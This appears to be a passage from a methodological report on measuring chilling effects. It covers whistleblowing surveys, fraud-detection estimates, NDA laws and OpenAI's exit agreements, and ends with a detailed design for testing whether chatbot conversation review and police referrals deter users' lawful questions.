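Whistleblower filings by American federal employees show how ambiguous such counts can be. PEER, a group that supports public employees who speak out, suggested two reasons for a steady fall in filings around the time of the Covid pandemic. People working from home saw less of conditions in the field, so they may have noticed less wrongdoing. The board that hears whistleblowers' cases also lacked a quorum, which may have made reporting seem pointless. PEER's *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025) then described a surge in disclosures while the White House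 was removing the heads of agencies that protect whistleblowers. Weaker protection should discourage reports, so employees were probably seeing more that they thought wrong, but people who expect to lose their jobs anyway also have less to fear from speaking.

### Asking who saw wrongdoing

The simplest way to isolate the chance of reporting is to ask employees whether they saw wrongdoing and, if so, whether they reported it. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has done this for decades. Its *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) compares surveys from 1983 and 1992, and its *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares 1992 with 2010. The last column below is the product of the two percentages.

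| Survey | Saw illegal or wasteful activity | Of those, reported it | Reporters per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 23% | 30% | 69 |
| 1992 | 18% | 50% | 90 |
| 1992, broader definition | 17.7% | 60.2% | 107 |
| 2010, broader definition | 11.1% | 65.0% | 72 |

Between 1983 and 1992, the number of people who reported wrongdoing rose by about 30 per cent, even though fewer people saw any. Between 1992 and 2010, it fell by a third, although witnesses had become slightly more willing to report. The total number of people reporting is therefore not a reliable measure of witnesses' willingness to report.

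The two 1992 rows come from the same survey. The higher figure counts everyone who did not tick "I did not report the activity", including people who told only a friend, a relative or a co-worker. That probably explains the ten-point gap. An evaluator should count only people who told someone with the power to act.

Witnesses also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. In 1992, 59 per cent of the witnesses who kept quiet thought that nothing would be done, and 33 per cent feared reprisal. Of every 1,000 employees, 90 had seen something and not reported it, but only about 30 of those gave fear as a reason. Some of the 30 may also have thought a report would be useless, and if so, protecting them from reprisal would not have been enough to make them report.

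The Board warns that these percentages are not rates of wrongdoing, because many employees may have seen the same incident. This matters for sizing the harm. Suppose 20 people know about a fraud and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent.

If fear halves each person's chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does so falls only to 64 per cent. With three witnesses it falls from 27 to 14 per cent, so fear reduces disclosure proportionately more when few people know the secret.

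Private-sector surveys give very different levels. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey U.S. Trends Report* (2025), 46 per cent of American employees had seen misconduct in 2023 and 64 per cent of those had reported it, down from 75 per cent in 2017. The Initiative, a membership body for corporate ethics staff, lists 26 kinds of misconduct in its global survey, while the Board asked one question about illegal or wasteful activity. A longer list reminds people of more incidents, so the fourfold difference in observed misconduct does not show that companies are four times as corrupt as the government. Comparisons are useful mainly between years of the same survey.

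According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), the share of American witnesses of misconduct who reported it fell from 71 to 62 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The share of reporters who perceived retaliation also fell, from 71 to 53 per cent. The people most likely to suffer retaliation could have stopped reporting, but that can explain little of the second fall. Of every 100 witnesses in 2020, about 50 reported and perceived retaliation. If all nine of the people who dropped out had come from those 50, the rate among the remaining 62 would still have been 67 per cent. Either retaliation became less common or the survey's online panel changed.

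### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Surveys cannot count wrongdoing that respondents never noticed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it using the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. When Andersen collapsed after the scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts. Journalists and investors were also looking for similar frauds.

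The study counts frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and if the extra scrutiny exposed all their frauds, then

normal chance of detection = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught.

The published totals imply that auditors exposed fraud at 7 of the 353 former clients (2.0 per cent) and 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.6 per cent). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an estimated chance of detection of 0.29.

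Dyck and colleagues' preferred estimate is that only a third of corporate fraud comes to light (0.33, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.45). That interval is too narrow for fraud, because they pooled the auditors' 21 fraud discoveries with 168 cases in which companies restated their accounts for reasons other than clerical error, and they acknowledge that restatements are not a measure of fraud. The 21 frauds alone give an interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.73.

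The headline estimate that 10 per cent of large companies commit securities fraud each year has a similar weakness. It comes from dividing the 3.4 per cent caught in an average year by 0.33, but the ratio for securities fraud itself was 0.47, which would give about 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33 because new auditors would not uncover things like price-fixing, so 0.47 is probably too high.

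The study underestimates undetected fraud if the scrutiny missed some of the former clients' frauds, and overestimates it if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with. In 1998–2000, 16.4 per cent of Andersen's clients had misstated accounts, compared with 13.7 per cent of other companies. That gap could easily be due to chance, and if it were real, it would raise the ratio for restatements from 0.34 to about 0.40. The researchers also found no significant difference between the two groups in 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. Andersen's clients do not seem to have been unusually prone to fraud or to getting caught.

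The ratio combines noticing fraud with reporting it, and it covers everyone who might expose a company, so it doesn't show that frightened employees are staying silent about two thirds of all fraud. An earlier study of fraud cases, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), found that employees, the media and industry regulators all played important parts in exposing fraud.

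An evaluator can borrow two methods from the design. The first is to count only misconduct that began before the event. The event can't have changed how much of it there was, so any change in reports must come from noticing or reporting. The second is to create the scrutiny deliberately. Suppose a company audits a random tenth of its departments and finds 20 problems per 100 departments, while ordinary reports reveal 6 per 100 in the rest. Because the audited departments were chosen at random, they should be no worse on average than the others. If the audits find everything, the usual chance of detection is therefore about 30 per cent. If a confidential survey in the audited departments shows that staff already knew about 12 of the 20 problems, then staff notice about 60 per cent of problems and report about half of those they notice.

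### When the law lets employees talk

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from sharing information. Companies use NDAs to protect trade secrets, but many also write them broadly enough to stop staff from describing how the company treated them. California and New Jersey barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work in 2019, and Illinois did the same in 2020. New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

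Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, looked for the effect in 3.65 million employer reviews on the website Glassdoor. The three states had passed other workplace laws at about the same time, so a simple comparison with other states would have mixed their effects. The researchers therefore used a triple difference. They compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer, before and after each law, and subtracted the same comparison for states without one. The estimate was −0.270 stars for an industry in which every worker has an NDA. In the average industry about 60 per cent do, so

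effect = −0.270 × 0.6 ≈ −0.16 stars,

or nearly 5 per cent of the average rating. A summary of the version published this year, the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), puts the fall at about 6 per cent.

That calculation compares the average industry with one that has no NDAs, which the data do not include. The share of workers with an NDA ranges from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional services, and the estimated difference between those two industries is 0.08 stars. The direction of the effect is more certain than its full size, which depends on the linear relationship continuing well below 41 per cent.

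The reviews suggest that ratings fell because people feared retaliation less, rather than because workplaces had got worse. The "cons" section became 8 per cent longer while the "pros" section did not grow, and the share of reviews mentioning harassment rose by about a fifth, from 1.9 per cent. Reviewers who gave three stars or fewer also became less likely to hide their job titles. Less fear of retaliation explains both the added criticism and the openness, whereas worse treatment would give people more to complain about but no obvious reason to reveal more about themselves. The job-title result is complicated by a change to Glassdoor's form in December 2018, just before California's law took effect, which made titles harder to leave out. The change affected all the groups similarly, so the triple difference should remove most of its effect.

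*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sites of the same company in different states and found that working conditions, measured partly by injuries and safety violations, improved after 13 states restricted NDAs. This makes it still less likely that worse workplaces explain the rise in complaints. If employers behave better once staff can talk, there is less wrongdoing to report, so the rise in complaints understates how much more willing staff have become to report it.

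Sockin and colleagues also examined complaints to government agencies, which are closer to whistleblowing than a bad review is. Sexual-harassment charges filed with the federal equal-employment agency rose by 26 per cent after the laws. If harassment itself had fallen by 10 per cent (an invented figure), the chance that an incident led to a charge would have risen by

1.26 ÷ 0.90 − 1 = 40 per cent.

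The 26 per cent estimate is weak evidence, though. The agency's figures have no breakdown by industry, so the estimate comes from an ordinary difference-in-differences, and the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment was encouraging people to come forward in the same years. Complaint-driven safety inspections rose by an estimated 43 per cent, but the result was not statistically significant, and Covid had given workers new hazards to complain about.

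Whistleblowers may also go to the press. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found more news about affected companies after such laws, and more negative news, especially about legal issues. An evaluator who monitored only an internal hotline would miss this increase.

### What people say they would do

Researchers who cannot find enough real whistleblowers often describe a situation, called a vignette, and ask people how they would respond. Because everyone is told about the same wrongdoing, researchers can study the decision to report it separately from whether people notice it. But as with the imagined threats in Penney's survey, the decision has no real consequences for respondents.

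In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange measured the gap between how many people say they would report misconduct and how many do. An experimenter asked 149 Dutch students to write an enthusiastic message recruiting friends for a study that he had described as traumatic. They could write it, refuse, or report him to an ethics committee by putting a form in a box. The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do.

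| | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The students overestimated their willingness to report about sevenfold. Evaluators can't simply divide employees' stated willingness by seven, because an employee with months to think, colleagues to consult and a career to lose is in a very different position from a student in a laboratory.

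Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples totalling 18,781 people and found that personal and workplace characteristics were more strongly related to what people intended to do than to what they did. Vignettes, which measure intentions, may therefore not show which safeguards matter most for conduct. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, compared intentions with conduct among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia, and points out that researchers keep repeating the complaint about relying on intentions with little evidence to support it.

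Money illustrates why the complaint deserves testing. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey, 97 per cent of federal employees said that danger to people's lives would be important in deciding whether to report, and only 16 per cent said the same of a cash award. Yet Dyck and colleagues found that monetary rewards significantly raised the chance of someone blowing the whistle in real corporate fraud cases. Federal employees may care less about money than people in business do, but survey respondents also have a reason to play down a motive that sounds greedy.

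### Employees watched by software

An employer that installs AI to scan staff messages may change all three factors at once. Some people will behave better because the software is monitoring them. The software may flag misconduct before any colleague notices it. And a witness may keep quiet because she expects the software to detect messages about what she saw.

The evaluator should therefore keep the software's alerts separate from reports by people. If alerts replace reports, employees will report less even though they are not afraid, much as programmers stopped posting questions once they had ChatGPT. A fall in reports about things the software cannot detect, such as a manager's threats in a corridor, is better evidence of fear.

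The employer could introduce the software in randomly chosen departments first. The evaluator could then compare how many reports each group of departments makes about incidents that happened before the installation. For example, if the software were installed in June, the evaluator would count reports made from June to August about incidents in March. People report less as time passes, but this should affect both groups similarly because the incidents are equally old. Someone other than the employer should also survey both groups anonymously, on a system that the software does not scan, about what people had seen, whom they had told and, if they had told nobody, why.

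Some reports will move to other channels. A nurse who no longer trusts the hospital's email may phone a regulator from home. The regulator then receives a warning that the hospital could have acted on early. The evaluator therefore needs the regulator's figures before calling the report suppressed.

### The exit agreements at OpenAI

Staff of AI companies may be the only people who know that a model failed a safety test or that a company skipped one. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed, and employees who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause that allowed it to. Within days, the company told former employees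 that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except where it had also promised not to criticise them.

In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, asked in an open letter for a right to warn the public about risks. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is not enough, because it covers illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The state laws that Sockin and colleagues studied have the same limit. They let an employee describe harassment, but don't necessarily let her say that her employer is releasing a model too soon.

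The following month, the Washington Post reported on a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and seek permission before talking to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

Comparing the amount of public criticism by former OpenAI staff before and after the company changed its policy would reveal little about the effect of the agreements. Criticism would almost certainly be higher afterwards, but the news stories that led OpenAI to end the restriction also gave critics an audience and a reason to speak. Several well-known safety researchers had also left that month, which increased the number of potential critics. Former staff of other AI companies would make a poor comparison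 group, because they read the same stories and some of them signed the same letter.

### What California and the EU will count

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents.

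These figures cannot be used for a before-and-after test of the law, because the protection began a year before the first report is due and there is no earlier count. The totals leave out concerns that employees raise only inside the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish how many employees it covers. The two annual reports also do not allow a reliable comparison of wrongdoing with whistleblowing, because many of the safety incidents will be ones that the companies chose to disclose.

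The number of reports will probably be very small. If employees made ten reports in one year and three in the next, the 70 per cent drop would not be statistically significant (p = 0.09).

The European Union's dates are more promising. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the EU extended its legal protection for whistleblowers to breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Comparing monthly counts from before and after that date might show whether protection brings more reports. But the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models started on the same day, so any rise could also come from people having more reason to report to an authority that can impose fines. The monthly counts may also be unavailable. EU countries must send the Commission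 yearly totals of the reports their own authorities receive, where they have them, but neither the AI Act nor the whistleblower directive requires the AI Office to publish a figure for its tool.

A repeated, confidential survey of AI company staff would come closer to measuring how likely they are to report a problem they have seen. Staff would say whether they had seen a serious safety problem in the past year, whom they had told and, if they had told no one, why not. The survey would need many respondents. If 300 people answered and 15 per cent had seen a problem, the estimated share who reported it would be based on 45 people, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. The questions would also have to use broad categories of problem, because a detailed answer could identify the respondent if, for example, only three people knew about a failed safety test.

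## Designing an evaluation of a deployed AI system

Suppose a chatbot provider is about to start using software to flag conversations that look threatening. Trained staff will read the flagged conversations and, in serious cases, may refer the user to the police. The provider wants to know how many lawful questions people will stop asking because of this policy. The design below combines the methods from the earlier sections. Figures without a named source are invented.

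The policy is realistic, since OpenAI already refers some users to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that scans users' messages and behaviour, reviewers who read flagged conversations in context, and a deeper investigation of a small number of cases. This design can no longer test that policy, because users have been hearing about it since 2025 and nobody can now record a clean baseline. But OpenAI could use the design whenever it extends the system, for example with the feature it announced in April 2026 that would notify a contact chosen by the user.

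### Sensitive and neutral topics

The evaluator starts with a list of about 30 topics in three groups. The first contains lawful subjects close to what the reviewers are looking for, such as violence, which OpenAI acknowledges people bring up to understand the news, write fiction or express fear and anger. The second contains private subjects unrelated to the policy, such as sexual health, debt and immigration. The third contains neutral subjects, such as cooking and spreadsheets. The list excludes explicit threats because the policy is supposed to deter them.

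Separating the first two groups helps to show what users believe about the review. If they understand that reviewers are looking for violence, questions in the first group should fall the most. If questions about sexual health fall just as much, users probably think that staff read everything.

People outside the company should decide which topics are sensitive, since an employee could choose topics where users' behaviour is unlikely to change. For a list of 30 topics, the evaluator could ask 400 raters to score ten topics each on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives about 133 ratings per topic. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, each average is accurate to about 0.2 points either way. Raters should score how uneasy they would feel if a reviewer read their question on the topic, and how much a person would lose by not asking it. Without the second score, the evaluator could count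 the missing questions but not judge how much they mattered.

The evaluator then fixes the list and the version of the software that sorts conversations into topics. If the provider updated that software during the study, a change in labelling could look like a change in behaviour.

### A baseline before anyone hears the news

For at least a year before the announcement, the provider should record weekly counts for each topic, the number of active accounts and the dates of any product changes. The baseline has to end before the first leak, which may come before the official announcement.

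The official date can also be too early. Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism that OpenAI disclosed its police referrals in August 2025 in the middle of a long blog post about mental health, so many users will have learned about them only from later news coverage. According to Tran and colleagues, researchers discovered in the same month that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared inadvertently, some containing passport numbers and medical records. If users asked fewer sensitive questions that month, a before-and-after comparison could not distinguish fear of the police from fear that their conversations would appear in search results.

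Before the announcement, the evaluator also draws up a fixed list of accounts. The main outcome is the number of sensitive conversations per listed account, whether or not its owner is still active.

### Who sees the notice, and when

The strongest version of the design randomises who learns about the policy, but the law limits this. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (European Data Protection Board, 2026) point out that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data. A provider therefore shouldn't review everybody's chats while informing only half of its European users.

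To avoid this problem, the provider could start the review and the notice together, in some regions earlier than in others. But if the review prevents violence, the later regions would go without that protection for weeks or months. Alternatively, the provider could start the review everywhere, explain it to everyone in the privacy information, and randomise when each user also sees a prominent banner in the chat window. This is usually the better choice because it doesn't delay the review for anyone. But it measures only what the banner adds, and will probably understate the effect of the whole policy because some people without the banner will know about the review anyway. A widely reported arrest like the one in Florida would narrow the difference further by frightening both groups.

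If the provider can stagger the notice only by region, it should choose the order at random. With eight regions and two starting every four weeks, there are 2,520 possible orders. The evaluator can use the same data to estimate the effect under each order, then count how many estimates are at least as large as the one under the real order. If 50 of the 2,520 are, the p-value is about 0.02. With two regions there are two possible orders, so the p-value can never be lower than 0.5, however many conversations the regions contain.

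The evaluator should compare regions that have just received the notice only with regions that are still waiting for it. Suppose an index of sensitive questions in the first region falls from 100 to 90 after the notice, then recovers to 96 as the fright fades. During that recovery, the second region receives the notice and its index falls from 100 to 90. Subtracting the first region's change from the second's gives −10 − 6 = −16, although the notice lowered the second region's index by only 10 points.

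Randomising individual users avoids most of these problems because it gives thousands of units to compare instead of eight. But users talk to each other and post screenshots, so some who weren't assigned the banner will still see it.

### How many conversations the study needs

Suppose sensitive topics make up 2.0 per cent of conversations and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a fall to 1.9 per cent, which is a loss of one sensitive question in 20. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a real change of that size, testing at the usual 5 per cent level, the number of conversations in each group or period is about

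n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²,

where p is the average of the two shares and δ is the difference between them. Here,

n = 16 × 0.0195 × 0.9805 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 306,000.

The 16 comes from how large a real effect must be to stand out from chance. An estimate is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 per cent of estimates to be significant, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in all. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result, because both groups contribute noise, gives 15.7, or about 16. As a check, a sample of 306,000 conversations would contain 6,120 sensitive ones at 2.0 per cent and 5,814 at 1.9 per cent. The difference of 306 is about 2.8 times its standard error of 108.

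This assumes that conversations are independent, but the same people come back. Someone with a chronic illness may ask about it every week, while her neighbour never asks about health at all. If each user has m conversations and r is the correlation between two conversations of the same user, the evaluator should multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 10 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 581,000 conversations from 58,000 users. If the evaluator compares the same users before and after the notice, lasting differences between users partly cancel out and the multiplier is smaller.

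The evaluator needs a larger sample if the design subtracts the change in a comparison region of the same size. Chance then affects four counts instead of two, and each count has to cover 612,000 conversations instead of 306,000. Errors in classifying conversations by topic also increase the sample needed. Suppose the software recognises 80 per cent of sensitive conversations and wrongly labels 0.5 per cent of the others as sensitive. The measured share then falls from 2.09 to 2.01 per cent, an apparent loss of 3.8 per cent when the true loss is 5 per cent. To detect it, the evaluator would need about 508,000 conversations per group, even before allowing for repeat users.

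These numbers are small only for a large chatbot company. Suppose an outside researcher recruits 300 people who have seen the notice and 300 who haven't, and each donates 50 conversations, for a total of 15,000 per group. Even if the conversations were independent, the study could reliably detect only a fall of at least 0.46 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of all sensitive questions. With the correlation of 0.1, the smallest detectable fall rises to about 1.1 points, or more than half of all sensitive questions.

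### What to conclude from a null result

A non-significant result from a smaller study does not rule out a chilling effect from the provider's policy. Suppose such a study has 50,000 independent conversations in each group and finds a fall of 0.03 points, which is not significant. If the true fall were 0.1 points, a study of this size would have only about a 21 per cent chance of detecting it.

The minimum detectable effect follows from turning the sample-size formula round:

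minimum detectable effect = 4 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For 50,000 conversations, this is 0.25 points, or one sensitive question in eight. The evaluator should calculate it before the study and publish it beside the estimate and its confidence interval. Here the interval runs from a fall of 0.20 points to a rise of 0.14, so the provider may have lost up to a tenth of its sensitive questions. With 306,000 conversations per group and the same estimate, the interval would run from a fall of 0.10 points to a rise of 0.04. The result would still not be statistically significant, but it would be evidence against any loss much larger than one sensitive question in 20.

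Readers also need the percentages converted into numbers of questions. For a provider with 200 million conversations a month, a loss of 0.1 percentage points is 200,000 questions a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the questions were about and how much violence the policy prevents, so the provider should say before the study how large a loss would make it change the policy.

### What each design rules out

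The table shows which of five other explanations for a fall in sensitive questions each design can rule out. "Yes" means the design rules out the explanation if the evaluator carries out the design well and has enough users or regions.

| Design | Season or earlier trend | New model on the same date | News about a sensitive subject | Users asked elsewhere | Annoyance, not fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
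| Before-and-after counts | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| The same, with neutral topics | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| The same, with regions that have no policy | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Notice staggered by region in random order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notice randomised by user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Record of which apps users open | No | No | No | Partly | No |
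| Survey of dropped questions and reasons | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Randomising who sees the notice rules out most other explanations, because a new model or a health scare reaches both groups. But it does not show why people reacted to the notice. A user who resents the policy, for example, may use the chatbot less. Neutral topics help separate resentment from fear, because resentment should also reduce questions about cooking, while fear should mostly affect questions about sensitive topics.

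Account bans are another possible cause. When OpenAI bans somebody for violence, it also tries to close that person's other accounts and stop new ones, so all their lawful questions disappear from the logs. Changes in the chatbot's answers can have a similar effect. In an April 2026 statement, OpenAI described training its models to notice subtle warning signs across long conversations. A novelist who keeps receiving cautious replies may give up on the chatbot without fearing anyone. If the provider randomises only the banner, both groups are subject to the same review and bans and use the same model.

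### False dates, unaffected topics and fake experiments

With two years of weekly data, the evaluator can check the method by estimating the "effect" at 80 placebo dates, one for each of 80 earlier weeks. If four of them show a drop at least as large as the one at the real date, then 5 of the 81 dates do, including the real one, or about 6 per cent. This is only a rough guide because neighbouring weeks share most of their data, but it accounts for the ordinary shocks that a textbook standard error leaves out.

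She can do the same with topics that the policy should not affect. If she tests 15 neutral topics separately and they are independent, there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one will show a significant change by luck alone. A significant change in a single neutral topic, such as gardening, is therefore no cause for alarm. If use falls across most of the neutral topics, however, something other than fear of reviewers is probably reducing it, or the notice has put people off the whole service.

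An evaluator who is randomising users can also run fake experiments on data from before the notice. The software randomly divides the accounts into two groups that were treated the same, tests for a difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. About 50 of the tests should be significant at the 5% level. If 150 are, the standard errors are too small, perhaps because the analysis counts repeat users as different people. The result of the real experiment would then look more certain than it is.

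The evaluator should preregister all of these choices with an independent registry before the first notice goes out. The preregistration should name the topics, the list of accounts, the main outcome, the length of the study, the sample size and the placebo checks, and commit the provider to publishing the result whatever it is. It should also forbid stopping the study early because of interim results, since a provider that checked the figures every week and stopped when they looked favourable could make a real loss look negligible.

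### When the survey and the logs disagree

Alongside the log study, the evaluator surveys a random sample from each group. As well as asking about dropped questions and the reasons for them, the survey asks whether people took those questions somewhere else and whether they know about the review. Suppose 40 per cent of users who saw the banner know, compared with 15 per cent of the others, and sensitive questions fell by 5 per cent. If the banner affected people only by informing them, the fall among those it informed was about

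5 ÷ (0.40 − 0.15) = 20 per cent.

To track displacement, the provider should count temporary chats and logged-out conversations. Volunteers in a separate panel could let the evaluator record which chatbots and search engines they open, but not what they type. If users who saw the banner start opening a rival chatbot more often, some of the missing questions have probably moved there.

The survey can find avoidance when the logs show no fall, and the two results may still be compatible. Suppose 8 per cent of users who saw the banner report dropping a question for fear of reviewers, compared with 5 per cent of the others. If each of them dropped one question, the banner suppressed 3 questions per 100 users. If users average 50 conversations a month and 2 per cent of these are sensitive, those 100 users have about 100 sensitive conversations a month. The survey therefore implies a loss of about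 3 per cent, which a log study designed to detect a 5 per cent fall would often miss. The 5 per cent of users who hold back in both groups don't affect the log comparison, although their silence may be part of the harm.

If the survey gap were 20 points instead of 3, it should appear in the logs. If it didn't, users might have toned down their questions without changing the topic, or asked them a few days later. The banner might also have made people more likely to attribute an ordinary decision to fear. To check, the evaluator could ask respondents for permission to compare their answers with the number of sensitive conversations on their own accounts. People who agree are probably less worried than average, so the comparison is better for checking whether answers match behaviour than for estimating how common avoidance is.

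If the logs show a fall in the behaviour but few people report holding back, some users may have adapted without noticing, as Penney's conformity theory suggests, and the most frightened may not have answered the survey.

### Counting without adding to the fear

To count sensitive questions, a provider has to label them, and a table showing who asked about abortion or debt is what worried users fear. Someone with a subpoena could also use it. The evaluation could therefore deter some of the questions whose absence it is meant to measure. If users in both groups know about the counting and it deters them equally, comparing the groups won't reveal this effect.

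Telling people that the data are for research may not reassure them. Tran and colleagues presented different purposes for sharing ChatGPT conversations, including AI research, advertising and fighting terrorism, and detected no difference in how acceptable people found the sharing.

The evaluator can use totals instead of a table of individuals. The software can randomly assign each account to one of 200 buckets within its study group. When a conversation ends, the software labels its topic, adds one to the bucket's total for that topic, and discards the label. Because each account stays in the same bucket, the variation between buckets reflects repeat users and gives a sound standard error. The provider would have to use the same kind of totals for the baseline, so it could link survey answers to individual accounts only for volunteers who had agreed to separate records.

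The GDPR gives extra protection to certain categories of data, including health and sexual orientation, so the provider also needs a legal basis for labelling them. The EDPB points out that collecting less data can itself reduce the risks a platform has to manage. If a provider kept fewer chats and its users believed this, they would have less to fear.

### Who should run the study

Only the provider can randomise the notice, and it has all the conversations. It also has a reason to prefer a reassuring answer, which it can get by running a small study. A regulator can demand documents but rarely has millions of users to experiment on. Outside researchers are more independent but can collect far too few donated conversations. The sensible arrangement is for the provider to randomise the notice and produce the bucket totals, while an outside team chooses the topics, holds the preregistration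 and analyses the results.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, may push a provider towards this kind of evaluation. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, so they do not yet apply as of early December 2026.

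Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires such services to assess systemic risks every year, and before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on privacy and on freedom of expression and information. A policy that stops people from asking lawful questions fits that description well. But the article does not mention chilling effects or require any particular method, so a provider could discuss the risk briefly without measuring it. Independent auditors examine compliance, and fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

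It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations never use it. The paper argues that the chat function could still count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess. If it does not, OpenAI might be able to leave out a private conversation about someone's anger, even though reviewers may read that conversation.

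### Getting the data

Article 40 of the DSA lets outside researchers request data for studying systemic risks. One part covers publicly accessible data, which is little help in studying private chats. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as weekly topic counts. EU DisinfoLab (2025) describes the procedure. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which decides whether to approve her as a vetted researcher and then sends the request to the company. The company may ask for changes before it provides the data, and the researcher must publish her results.

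OpenAI publishes its DSA reports through an Irish company, so researchers' requests for ChatGPT data will probably go to the Irish regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says they can also apply through the regulator in their own institution's country, which makes a first assessment and forwards it to Ireland.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk in September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that regulators had not yet approved any request for non-public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine had written twelve days earlier that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, was already using this kind of access to investigate Google. The two accounts conflict, although AlgorithmWatch may have applied for the data but not yet received it.

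According to Bruns, researchers must also have no commercial interest in the work, meet strict security standards and show that they cannot get the data elsewhere. They must apply separately for each platform, and can request data only from services that the Commission has designated. A researcher could therefore request data from both OpenAI and Google to see whether questions had moved from ChatGPT to Google Search, but could not use Article 40 to track questions that moved to a smaller chatbot without that designation.

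Article 40 also does not let researchers make a company run an experiment, but they can ask for the records of one it has already run. According to Bruns, researchers have asked for data from the A/B tests in which platforms constantly try out new features on some of their users. If a provider had tested different wordings of its notice, those records might contain a randomised study of the chilling effect.

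### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does less to require such a study. As enacted in 2024, its duty to assess effects on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI, and to certain credit and insurance uses. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain, including the groups affected and the specific risks to them. The organisation carries it out before first use and need not measure what people later stop doing. An ordinary consumer chatbot falls outside this duty. A public hospital that used AI to monitor its staff's behaviour would probably fall within it, but only from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that an amendment has postponed the rules for this kind of high-risk system until then.

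The makers of the most advanced models have separate duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code mentions privacy and freedom of expression as examples of risks that companies should consider, but doesn't include them in the four risks that every signatory has to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to very capable models. People fear human reviewers and the police because of the provider's policy rather than the model's abilities, so a company could reasonably conclude that the code doesn't cover this harm.

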